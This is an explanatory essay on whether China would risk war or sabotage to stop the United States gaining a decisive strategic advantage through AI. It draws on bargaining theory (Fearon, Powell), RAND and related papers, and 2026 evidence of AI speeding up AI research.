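# Would China risk war to stop the United States gaining a decisive strategic advantage through AI?

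## The question and its background

Several American AI companies openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual work. Some strategists expect the first country with such systems to be able to dominate every rival, and the United States has a fair chance of being that country. If Chinese leaders came to share this expectation, they would believe that American AI projects might leave China unable to refuse American demands, though nobody could say when. They could attack the projects before then, but an attack might start a war between two nuclear powers, possibly over a danger that would never have materialised.

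Attacking is only one of China's options. It could do nothing, which is more reasonable than it sounds because superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction if they have no concrete evidence of it. China could also try to catch up by building its own systems or stealing American ones. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, a very large file of numbers, has the model. China could bargain for limits on both countries, secretly sabotage American projects, or attack them openly.

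These options affect one another. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a dilemma for American planners. If Chinese spies can get into an American project, China may keep pace with it, and if they can't, China may turn to force. A government that can still catch up has less reason to risk an attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China does, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. Katzke and Futerman think that both governments would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. That would make trust and verification the main obstacles to a deal. China could also negotiate, steal and prepare sabotage at the same time.

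### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in all strategically important fields. In most of the scenarios that worry strategists, AGI leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion. This is a period of rapid progress that begins when AI systems do most AI research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next.

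A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can impose its preferred outcomes on every rival and keep doing so. The last part is easy to overlook. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, use a definition on which the holder can sustain the position indefinitely. An ordinary military lead buys far less. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and failed to get what it fought for in either. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, cites those two wars and Iraq to argue that being "merely much more powerful" does not suffice to subjugate a weaker country. (Iraq is a less clean example, since the invasion did bring down Saddam Hussein.)

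A decisive strategic advantage also requires more than the power to destroy a rival. China and the United States can already do each other terrible damage with nuclear weapons, but neither can give the other orders. The EA Forum glossary entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be a much higher bar than the threat of destruction.

The hard historical case is the period after 1945 when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Commenters argued over it in Katja Grace's online reading group (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014). One thought that an America without moral constraint could have bombed Soviet cities and gone on to dominate the world. Another answered that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent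 takeover* adds that bombing twenty Soviet cities would have been a moral catastrophe, whereas a state with superintelligence might, in the imagined case, disarm every other country at the click of a switch without killing anyone. Much of the fear of an AI-enabled advantage depends on disarmament being that easy and bloodless, which would remove one of the reasons for holding back.

A preemptive attack is one made because a rival is believed to be about to strike. For example, a country might see its neighbour's bombers taking on fuel and weapons, and hit the airfield that night. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, as when a country destroys a bomber factory whose foundations have just been poured because it fears the threat the factory will pose in ten years. A Chinese attack on American AI projects would normally be preventive, since no American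 strike on China would be imminent. Some authors use the terms differently, and Katzke and Futerman write "preemptive" where most political scientists would write "preventive".

The factory also illustrates two ideas that recur in explanations of preventive war. The first is what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a state that will soon be stronger cannot make a believable promise not to exploit its strength. The neighbour may promise never to use the bombers against anyone, but the country cannot count on it to keep that promise once it has them. The second is a closing window, the limited time in which an attack can still work. Once the bombers have left the factory and scattered to a dozen airfields, destroying the building would not remove the threat.

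Sabotage is covert or deniable damage to a rival's AI project, by cyber or physical means, that stops short of open armed attack. Malicious code that ruins months of work at an American laboratory is sabotage if nobody can prove who sent it. If Chinese missiles hit the same company's data centre, the two countries are in an armed conflict, whatever their governments call it. A kinetic attack destroys things physically, and it can be either sabotage or an open armed attack. For example, a bomb that unidentified agents leave at an electricity substation is kinetic sabotage.

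### From Bostrom to the papers of 2025

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as Mateusz quotes him, where "it" could be a company, a government or the AI itself. For most of the following decade the phrase stayed within a small community of people who worried about AI, and politicians who spoke of an AI race with China often seemed to mean an economic contest.

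That changed in 2024, which Mateusz attributes mostly to two essays. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The other essay was *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

Aschenbrenner argues that once AI systems can do scientific research, vast numbers of copies will work day and night and soon turn roughly human-level systems into superhuman ones. The leading country could then use them to develop weapons, making decades of military progress in a few years. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of twenty or thirty years destroyed the Iraqi army in a hundred-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that in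 a fast intelligence explosion a lead of months might be enough, even against a country with nuclear weapons. In a line that Katzke and Futerman quote, he writes that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He still considers China a serious competitor because he expects it to be able to outbuild the United States in electricity and data centres and steal the algorithms it lacks. He therefore concludes that the United States must get there first, with enough of a lead to slow down for safety when it needs to.

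*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists about how to run and protect a national programme, credits this essay with bringing the idea of a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence into the mainstream. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund such a programme to acquire AGI. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to develop AGI for a decisive advantage.

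Katzke and Futerman, writing a month later, asked what the losing side would do, given the assumptions behind the race. If superintelligence brings military dominance and governments understand this, then a Chinese government that cares about its survival should see an American project as a mortal threat, and it might risk war to stop it. They saw only three ways for the United States to race without a serious danger of war, and considered none of them promising. China might fail to grasp what superintelligence means, but then America has no rival to race against. America might hide its progress, but that is hard when the project needs so much electricity, construction and equipment. Or China might expect to win, which implies a contest so close that neither side can spare time for safety. The whole argument is conditional, so someone who doubts that superintelligence would bring dominance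 can accept every step and still expect no attack.

Papers published in 2025 directly addressed the possibility of an attack. One influential proposal was Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim that great powers will deter each other from bids for AI dominance by threatening to disable the projects. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash at the research organisation RAND, examined what drives states to preventive attack and applied the findings to artificial general intelligence (AGI). A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also found an attack relatively more likely from a country trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. If that is right, the United States would be more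 tempted to attack if it were ahead than China would be if it were behind, the reverse of the scenario most people have in mind.

No consensus followed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argued that faster AGI development could make great-power relations more stable, while Miles Brundage warned that unrestrained competition risks disaster. Patell and Guest observe that estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict "vary dramatically", with MAIM's proponents at the high end and the RAND researchers at the low end.

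### Private laboratories and nuclear states

The American AI projects that China might fear belong to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which are private companies with commercial customers and are not run by the military. Patell and Guest doubt that this would reassure Beijing much. The American government buys most of its weapons from private contractors, and it can buy AI in the same way. In 2025 the Defense Department's AI office made awards to all four companies with a ceiling of $200 million. The government might also develop closer ties with the companies as AI becomes more important.

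Chinese officials might also believe that AI firms and the state are more closely linked than they are. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go. The military researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities". This is modest evidence, since it concerns one program and the opinions of researchers, who do not decide on war. Still, American politicians do little to discourage this view. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

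The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Each is usually deterred from attacking by the other's second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States might be able to win an all-out war with China and still be unwilling to lose one major city in the process. The fear of a decisive American advantage is largely a fear that AI could take away China's ability to retaliate. China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, though its recent nuclear build-up has led some observers to doubt this commitment. The policy would still allow China to attack American data centres with cyberattacks or conventional missiles.

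### Sabotage, risk and deliberate war

People who ask whether China would "go to war over AI" may mean any of three decisions, and a confident answer about one can be of very little use in predicting the others.

Chinese leaders might sabotage American AI projects without expecting a war. Rendall and colleagues think states might well try cyberattacks, though it is unclear whether these would work. How dangerous sabotage would be depends on the American response, which Chinese planners have to guess. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States declare how it would respond to the theft or sabotage of its AI, and describes the lack of a clear posture as a significant gap in American strategy.

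Accepting a serious risk of war is a different decision. Leaders hope that the fighting will stay limited, but know that it may not. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government did not want a nuclear war, but it seriously risked one by blockading Cuba to get Soviet missiles removed. Rendall and colleagues think that China or the United States might take a similar risk to keep a rival from a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The limited attack that Katzke and Futerman describe also carries this risk, because its appeal depends on the attacker's belief that the war can be contained. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes a similar argument from the RAND paper, that leaders who expect AGI to leave them at their enemies' mercy "might roll the iron dice"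 if they believe that force can prevent this without bringing on a general war.

To start a war deliberately, Chinese leaders would have to expect a major war with the United States and choose it anyway. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country doing so to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "ostensibly harmless activity". A data centre in the middle of an intelligence explosion may look much like any other from the outside. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, adds that there is no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack. AI progress may never present Chinese leaders with an event as definite as the arrival of missiles in Cuba was for Kennedy.

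The question of whether China would risk war mainly concerns the middle decision, on which the literature is least settled. A reader could accept RAND's judgement that war is improbable and still expect sabotage. Chinese leaders who had approved only sabotage might also find themselves in a war, for example if a cyberattack meant to spoil a training run also cut power to a hospital and investigators traced it to the Chinese military.

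## When a preventive attack is worth the risk of war

Chinese leaders considering an attack on American AI projects would have to weigh the danger of an American advantage against the danger of war. A simple model comparing the two shows what they would have to believe for an attack to make sense to them. It cannot predict what China will do, because nobody knows the right numbers to put into it.

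### The threshold

Let p be the chance that the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage if China never attacks. Let h be the chance that the United States would then use that advantage to destroy China's independence, and let L be China's loss if it did. If China never attacks, its expected loss is p × h × L.

An attack would remove only a share of this danger, r. It would also bring an added chance w of a major war, which would cost China W, and other costs C that China would pay even without a major war, such as sanctions and lost trade. Attacking beats never attacking if phrL, the danger removed, is greater than wW + C, the cost of removing it. Dividing both sides by hrL gives the threshold:

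p > (wW + C) / (hrL)

The numbers here and below are only illustrative. Suppose L is 100, W is 60 and C is 5. Suppose also that Chinese leaders think the United States is as likely as not to abuse its advantage (h = 0.5), and that an attack would remove 40 per cent of the danger (r = 0.4) but add a 50 per cent chance of major war (w = 0.5). The expected harm from attacking would then be 35, and the attack could prevent an expected harm of at most 20. Attacking would be worthwhile only if the probability of the United States gaining the advantage were above 1.75. Since no probability is higher than 1, these leaders should not attack even if they are certain that the advantage is coming.

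Other leaders might be more afraid of the United States and more confident in their own forces. If they put h at 0.9, r at 0.8 and w at 0.3, the expected loss from attacking falls to 23, the loss an attack could prevent rises to 72, and the threshold drops to about 0.32. They should prefer attacking to never attacking once they see a one-in-three chance of an American advantage. The two groups could therefore agree about the progress of American AI and still differ on whether to attack.

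Setting W at 60 treats a major war as bad but less bad than losing independence, which is reasonable for a conventional war in the Pacific but not for a nuclear exchange that kills hundreds of millions of people. If W is 1,000, even the more alarmed leaders, when certain that the advantage is coming, should attack only if they think the added chance of such a war is below 7 per cent. At p = 0.5, the limit is about 3 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman's argument depends so heavily on the attacker's belief that the fighting would stay limited.

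Leaders can also easily overestimate r, because an attack that reduces the chance of an American advantage might also make the United States more hostile. Suppose an attack cuts the chance of an advantage by 40 per cent, but the chance that the United States would use one against China rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because China has bombed its data centres. The danger is then 0.6 × (0.8 / 0.5) = 0.96 of what it was, so the attack has removed only 4 per cent of it. This matters most to leaders who are unsure of American intentions, since those who already assume the worst don't think the United States could become much more hostile.

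A rival's doubts also compound. Patell and Guest point out that it might be unsure whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether the United States would want to use it to threaten the rival's survival. (In the model, p combines the first two doubts and h covers the third.) If leaders with the more alarmed views on r and w are 70 per cent sure on each point, the danger that an attack would remove is worth about 27, more than the cost of 23. If they are 60 per cent sure on each, it is worth about 17 and they should hold back. The decision to risk war can therefore depend on a difference of ten percentage points, which no intelligence service could reliably measure. Patell and Guest add that the rival might expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case L would be smaller too.

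### Attacking now or waiting

The comparison so far has been between attacking and never attacking. Chinese leaders could also wait, watch the American projects, and attack only if the danger became clear, but by then it might be too late for an attack to work.

G stands for hrL, the gain from an attack if the American advantage really is coming, and K stands for wW + C, what China loses by attacking. For the more alarmed leaders, G is 72 and K is 23. An attack today is worth pG − K compared with never attacking. Suppose China will eventually learn for certain whether the advantage is coming, and q is the chance that, if it is coming, China finds out too late to stop it. Waiting is then worth p(1 − q)(G − K), because China attacks only if the advantage is coming and there is still time to stop it.

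At p = 0.5, attacking now is worth 13 and waiting is worth 24.5(1 − q), so waiting is better unless q is above about 0.47. Leaders whose p is well over the 0.32 threshold should therefore still wait if they think they have a better than even chance of learning the truth in time.

| Chance of an American advantage (p) | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting if the window is sure to stay open | Attack now if the chance of missing the window (q) exceeds |
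|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.8 | 19.6 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 24.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 27.4 | 34.3 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 41.8 | 44.1 | 0.05 |

Waiting lets China avoid an unnecessary attack if the United States was never going to gain a decisive advantage. The more certain leaders become that the advantage is coming, the less they gain by waiting. When they put its probability, p, at 0.9, a 5 per cent chance of missing the window, q, is enough to make an immediate attack the better choice. A government could therefore wait for years and then quickly come to favour an attack, without becoming more aggressive or more afraid of what the United States would do. A fast intelligence explosion would make this worse because it would raise both p and q.

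Intelligence is never perfect, and the worse it is, the weaker the case for waiting. China might, for example, wait for a report that an American laboratory has handed nearly all its research over to AI, and that report could be false or come too late. Suppose China gets the report in time in 80 per cent of the cases where the United States is on course for a decisive advantage, and also gets it in 30 per cent of the cases where the United States is not. At p = 0.5, waiting is then worth about 16, more than the 13 from attacking at once. If the 80 per cent falls to 60, waiting is worth only about 11, and attacking at once is better.

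It can also draw in leaders who would otherwise have stayed out. A Chinese government that puts p at 0.2 would not attack today. If the more reliable of these two alarms went off, it should raise its estimate to 0.4, which is over the threshold, and attack if it had no time to check. Three in five attacks by governments in this position would be aimed at an advantage that was never coming, even though each attack was a sensible decision given the evidence.

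### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides could otherwise keep, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Strongland and Weakville. If Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, the two can divide whatever is in dispute roughly in proportion to their strength and avoid the destruction. Why couldn't the United States and China do the same, with the United States promising to leave China alone?

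The standard answer comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which argues that an explanation of war must show both why war looked attractive to someone and why the two sides failed to find a deal they would have preferred. Fearon considered two explanations convincing. One is that states know more than their rivals about their own strength and resolve, and have reason to exaggerate them. The other is a commitment problem, in which states cannot rely on each other to keep a deal that would suit both. Fearon thinks preventive wars come about in this second way.

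In his model, two states divide something valuable in every period, for ever. The rising state makes a demand each time, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war decides the division from then on. The rising state's chance of winning is p₁ now and will increase to p₂ in the next period. (These are chances of winning a war, and have nothing to do with the p of the earlier calculation.) Once it is stronger, it will demand as much as the declining state would concede rather than fight. The best it can do in the meantime is to let the declining state have everything for one period. This may not be enough, and the declining state prefers to fight now if

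δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is the declining state's cost of fighting and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the states value the next period compared with this one.

Fearon stresses that a declining state can go to war because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. His example is the Gulf War of 1991. Nobody thought that Iraq would invade the United States if it conquered Kuwait and then Saudi Arabia, but with that much oil it could have driven hard bargains with the United States, which depended on the oil. Chinese leaders could likewise fear an American advantage without expecting an American invasion. They would only need to expect terms on Taiwan, trade or their own form of government that they could not refuse.

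In Fearon's model, preventive war can happen even when both states know each other's strength and motives and the rising state isn't especially greedy. This is a rather bleak result for diplomacy, because even an American president who meant no harm, and whom Beijing believed, could not bind the more powerful United States of the future. Fearon does not claim that uncertainty about intentions is unimportant.

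He mentions two ways to avoid a preventive war. The first is for the declining state to make a believable commitment to fight later rather than give in. If the United States knew that China would resist anyway, it would gain less from its new strength, and China would have less reason to attack early. A reliable nuclear deterrent does roughly this, so the risk of an early attack depends heavily on whether AI could take that deterrent away. The second is for the rising state to give up or share some of its new strength. European powers did this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when a state that had gained territory let its rivals make gains as compensation. A modern version might be an agreement that keeps American and Chinese AI at similar levels, although checking which country has the better model is much harder than checking who owns a province.

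#### How large the shift has to be

Robert Powell, another political scientist, worked out a more general condition. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, compares two quantities. The first is how much the rising state's position will improve by the next period, where a state's position means what it could secure by fighting. The other is the value that fighting would destroy. If M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and the declining state can each secure by fighting, and B is the value of everything they have to divide, then bargaining must break down when

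δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

War comes when the discounted shift in power is larger than the two states' combined costs of fighting. Fearon's version includes only the declining state's cost, because his rising state makes all the demands and keeps everything that peace saves. Powell includes both states' costs because he considers the most that the rising state could credibly offer the declining state, which can include whatever both save by not fighting.

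The condition is simpler if the two states care about the future almost as much as the present. Suppose war would destroy a fraction d of what they are fighting over, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to go up by Δ. War follows if Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a fifth of the value, the rising state's chance of winning has to go up by more than 25 percentage points. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough. If the states are evenly matched, the chance can rise only from 50 to 100 per cent, so the condition cannot be met when war would destroy a third or more of the value.

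This suggests that a deliberate all-out war is fairly unlikely, because a nuclear war between China and the United States would surely destroy more than a third of what either side values. It is less informative about limited attacks, because in Fearon's and Powell's models the winner of a war settles the dispute permanently. Destroying a few American data centres with missiles would settle very little, since the United States could rebuild them. An all-out war might settle the dispute but would do China far too much damage, so China would have to find something in between, perhaps a limited strike that delayed the American projects long enough for it to catch up.

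Powell shows that the basic problem is the same even when the two sides are fighting over something they can't divide, such as a country's independence. A war of this kind is like a lottery, and both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds and avoid the destruction. No government would draw lots for its independence because the loser would refuse to honour the result, so the obstacle is again that neither side can commit to accepting a loss.

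Powell also describes a motive for war that doesn't depend on a sudden shift in power. A state might be able to deter its rival indefinitely, but only by spending a great deal on arms every year. It may then prefer to fight once to remove the threat, if it expects to lose less by fighting than by paying for deterrence forever. For China, the equivalent would be an endless AI race that it could keep up with but could hardly afford. This would be a reason for war even if the United States never came close to a decisive advantage, though the risk of nuclear war again makes the expected losses from fighting very large.

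#### What doubt does to the shift

The simple version of Powell's condition assumes that everyone knows the shift is coming, though Powell notes that the more general version allows for chance. With AI nobody knows this, so the expected shift matters instead. Suppose superintelligence would raise the American chance of winning a war by 40 percentage points, and war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake. If superintelligence is certain to arrive in the next period, the shift is well over the required 25 points. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected shift is only 20 points, and both sides are better off with a bargain. War would make sense for China only if it thought the chance was above 62.5 per cent.

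*Peaceful Uncertainty* makes a related argument about the whole family of models, most of which assume that states know about power shifts in advance. The paper instead assumes that states estimate future shifts from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems can still cause war under this assumption, but less often than the older models predict. It is unclear how well this applies to AI. Governments that extrapolate from past capabilities will tend to underestimate an intelligence explosion, which keeps the peace until they notice their mistake. They might then have to revise their estimates sharply and quickly.

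More information can make leaders more willing to fight. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, whose leaders made concessions to Hitler partly because they didn't know how much he wanted. As they learned more, they realized that satisfying him would take more concessions than they were willing to make, and in September 1939 they went to war. Chinese leaders who are unsure about American aims might be similarly patient now and less patient later.

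However, a declining state that is unsure of its rival's intentions can respond with limited containment instead of war, according to *Hedging for Better Bets*. Containment gives a hostile rival less to gain by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. Even when the shift in power is large, rational states in this model fight preventive wars only if they know that the rising state's goals are incompatible with their own. China could contain the United States in this limited sense by restricting exports of critical minerals, stealing AI secrets, or building more nuclear weapons. It could do any of these without deciding now whether a future American government would abuse a decisive advantage.

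### Programmes that a rival cannot see clearly

Fearon and Powell take the shift in power as given, as if it came from population growth, but people would have to decide to build superintelligence. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments of this kind. They argue that this changes the conclusion, because there is no war if the rival can see the investment perfectly. The state tempted to build the weapon knows that its rival would attack first, so it doesn't build it.

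Peace can break down when the investment is hidden. Suppose the United States could run a secret project and China would be willing to attack it. If China assumed there was no project and relaxed, the United States would have good reason to start one and present China with the finished result. But China would have good reason to attack if the United States always ran such a project. Each side therefore has to act unpredictably, and China will sometimes attack when there is no project. Debs and Monteiro conclude that states may strike preventively "even without conclusive evidence of militarization".

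The peaceful half of their result is roughly the theory behind MAIM, which is that nobody will try for dominance if the projects are visible and the threat of attack is credible. This requires two things that are doubtful in the case of AI. First, China's threat has to be believable, but with the more cautious numbers from the threshold calculation, an attack would hurt China more than it helped even if an American advantage were certain. Second, the United States has to be able to give up the dangerous investment without losing more than it is willing to lose. A government that cancels a secret bomb programme loses only the bomb, but one that stopped its companies from building better AI would also lose a large part of its economic growth, and it might not regard the companies' work as a military investment at all.

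*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models the problem over time, with one state working on nuclear weapons while another watches with imperfect information. Luck partly determines both how fast the work progresses and when the watching state finds out. Unless the two make a deal, the watching state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. This policy fails in the same ways as waiting for an alarm. Sometimes the weapon arrives as a surprise, sometimes a suspected breakthrough causes a crisis, and sometimes the watching state may fight a war by mistake. Bas and Coe also compared the model with real nuclear programmes. In most cases where one state might have attacked another's programme, they found that the programme's progress, and what intelligence services believed about it, explained the outcome.

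In an online appendix, Bas and Coe prove that war does not occur in this model once the weapon exists, because both sides prefer terms that reflect the new balance of power. If AI followed the same pattern, the risk of war would be highest just before an American advantage seemed complete, and China would be unlikely to start a war afterwards. But AI development may lack the fairly clear end point of a nuclear programme, so Chinese leaders might believe several times that they were in the dangerous period, or might not notice it at all.

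Their most surprising result is that efforts to prevent proliferation can encourage it, for example when a state slows its rival's nuclear programme or gets better at monitoring it. One possible reason is that a state with good intelligence can wait longer before it attacks, which makes the early years of a programme safer for the state that runs it. Chicago Policy Review's summary of the research, *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, lists sabotage, missile defence and the ability to attack preventively among the policies that may backfire this way. Greater openness about American AI could likewise make a mistaken Chinese attack less likely while making the race more attractive to Americans. Whether the openness would be worthwhile depends on how dangerous the race is in other respects.

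In another paper, Bas and Coe show that the two states can make a deal instead only if they would otherwise face a costly conflict. A deal is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and unlikely in between. A late deal has to be more generous to the state with the programme and is backed by the threat of immediate conflict, whereas an early deal might rely on sanctions. A state that expects the generous late deal will therefore turn down the early one. If this carries over to AI, the United States could get better terms from China by pressing on until superintelligence seemed close, but that is also when China would be most tempted to attack.

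### RAND's assessment

The RAND study is the most direct application of this theory to AI. Burdette and Demelash cite Fearon, Debs and Monteiro, and Bas and Coe, and build a framework of variables that make preventive war more or less likely. They ask how AGI would affect international stability if rapid technical progress continues, and conclude that war is improbable even then.

In the terms of the threshold calculation, the gamble in the passage that Clark quotes makes sense only if p, h, L and r are all high and w is low. An attack would not make sense for leaders who are terrified of American AI but doubt that they can stop it, or for leaders who are sure that they could destroy the data centres but expect a nuclear war to follow. The same government would have to hold all of the necessary beliefs at once, while there was still time to act. That is a good reason to consider an attack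 unlikely, but the beliefs are not independent, and visible evidence of an intelligence explosion could strengthen several of them at once.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examined three scenarios and found that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI was relatively more likely than an attack to prevent a monopoly. The threshold model also suggests why. A country that already has AGI knows that the technology works, so it has much less doubt about what its rival is about to gain. It may also be able to use its AGI to attack more effectively and to defend itself against retaliation. A country trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, against an opponent that is ahead.

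If the United States would be tempted to attack Chinese projects to keep a monopoly, Chinese leaders should raise their estimate of h, which lowers their own threshold for attacking. They might also consider preemption. Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. In his model, no peaceful settlement can hold if striking first, rather than being struck first, improves a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself, and points out that European leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. He thinks it more plausible that the advantage of striking first makes other disputes harder to settle.

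*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses the same theory but reaches a more worrying conclusion. It claims that both of Fearon's explanations, and commitment problems in particular, contribute to a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. It disagrees with RAND mostly about what leaders will believe and what an attack could achieve, which game theory cannot settle.

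### Who does the calculating

In all of these models, a country acts like one person with stable goals who weighs the evidence correctly. Katzke and Futerman say that they assume states are rational and well informed without arguing for it. Fearon says in a footnote that he has left out leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while their people bear the burden, though he calls such leaders "very important empirically".

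In China's case, L depends on whose loss is counted. An American-led world order that removed the Communist Party from power would be a total loss for the people who decide on war, but many other Chinese people would lose much less. If the loss is 100 for the leadership and 40 for the average citizen, and the more alarmed leaders' other numbers stay the same, the leadership's threshold for attacking is still 0.32, while the citizen's is 0.80. But a lost war could also bring down the Party, which would make W higher for its leaders than for anyone else. It is therefore hard to say whether rule by a small group makes China more or less willing to risk war.

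Commitment problems can also arise between factions within a country. Powell describes a mechanism in which power is shifting between domestic groups that cannot make binding promises to each other about how to share what the country has. This can lead to a foreign war that a unified state would not have fought. For example, a Chinese general who expects to lose influence as AI replaces his branch of the armed forces might argue for a strike while his forces still matter. This example is speculation, but the mechanism does not require anyone to be irrational.

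The United States also has more than one decision-maker, and its intentions can change. Officials leave office, and those who remain can change their minds, perhaps more readily when they see dominance within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, which the usual models of reassurance leave out because they assume that a state's intentions stay the same. A reassuring signal from one president is weak evidence of what the next one intends, which makes h harder to estimate and harder for the United States to reduce.

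An expected change of leader can also be a reason to wait. PRI (2021) describes an argument by the political scientist Robert Schub, who imagines a hostile Narnia whose leader is about to be replaced. If the new leader turns out to be more peaceful, attacking now would have wasted a chance of an easier peace, and if not, weapons bought in the meantime will still be useful in a later war. The United States holds a presidential election every four years, so Chinese leaders can nearly always hope for a different president. But the argument only works if the window for an attack is likely to stay open until the next inauguration, which could be too far away in a fast intelligence explosion.

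It is also unclear whether people react to shifting power as the models assume, a question Tingley takes up in *Rising Power on the Mind*. The threshold formula adds up expected losses, so a 50 per cent chance of losing 100 counts the same as a certain loss of 50. A leader who cannot bear to be remembered for surrendering might attack even when attacking has the higher expected loss, and a leader who is afraid to give an order that could kill millions might hold back even when attacking has the lower one.

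## Whether the United States could reach a decisive advantage

The United States could gain a decisive strategic advantage over China through AI only if three things happened. AI would have to improve itself so quickly that it left today's systems far behind. The American lead would have to last long enough to produce new weapons or overwhelming wealth. And those weapons or that wealth would have to overcome China's ability to answer an attack with nuclear weapons. The evidence for such rapid self-improvement became much stronger in 2026, but nuclear retaliation is still a very large obstacle.

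The probability p in the threshold calculation is the product of these three chances, if each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If all three are 70 per cent, p is about 0.34, just over the 0.32 at which the more alarmed Chinese leaders should prefer attacking to never attacking. If the chance of overcoming China's deterrent is only 50 per cent, p falls to about 0.25 and they should hold back. (Beijing would of course act on its own estimates, which may be quite different.)

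### Can AI progress run away?

AI systems already do much of the everyday work of AI research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim in May that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other measures from the laboratories. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared research decisions by humans and by Claude, its Mythos Preview model beat the humans 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

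Most of these figures measure activity, and a laboratory can produce a lot of code without making much progress. At Google, AI writes more than 75 per cent of production code, but only 11.9 per cent of code submissions had little human involvement, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI.

Better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, see internal data and interview staff over eleven weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company therefore made about two years of progress in one. METR attributed most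 of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to make a model, did not cause it.

Human researchers still run AI development. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. The *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute published at the end of November likewise describes people as setting the priorities and judging which results to pursue.

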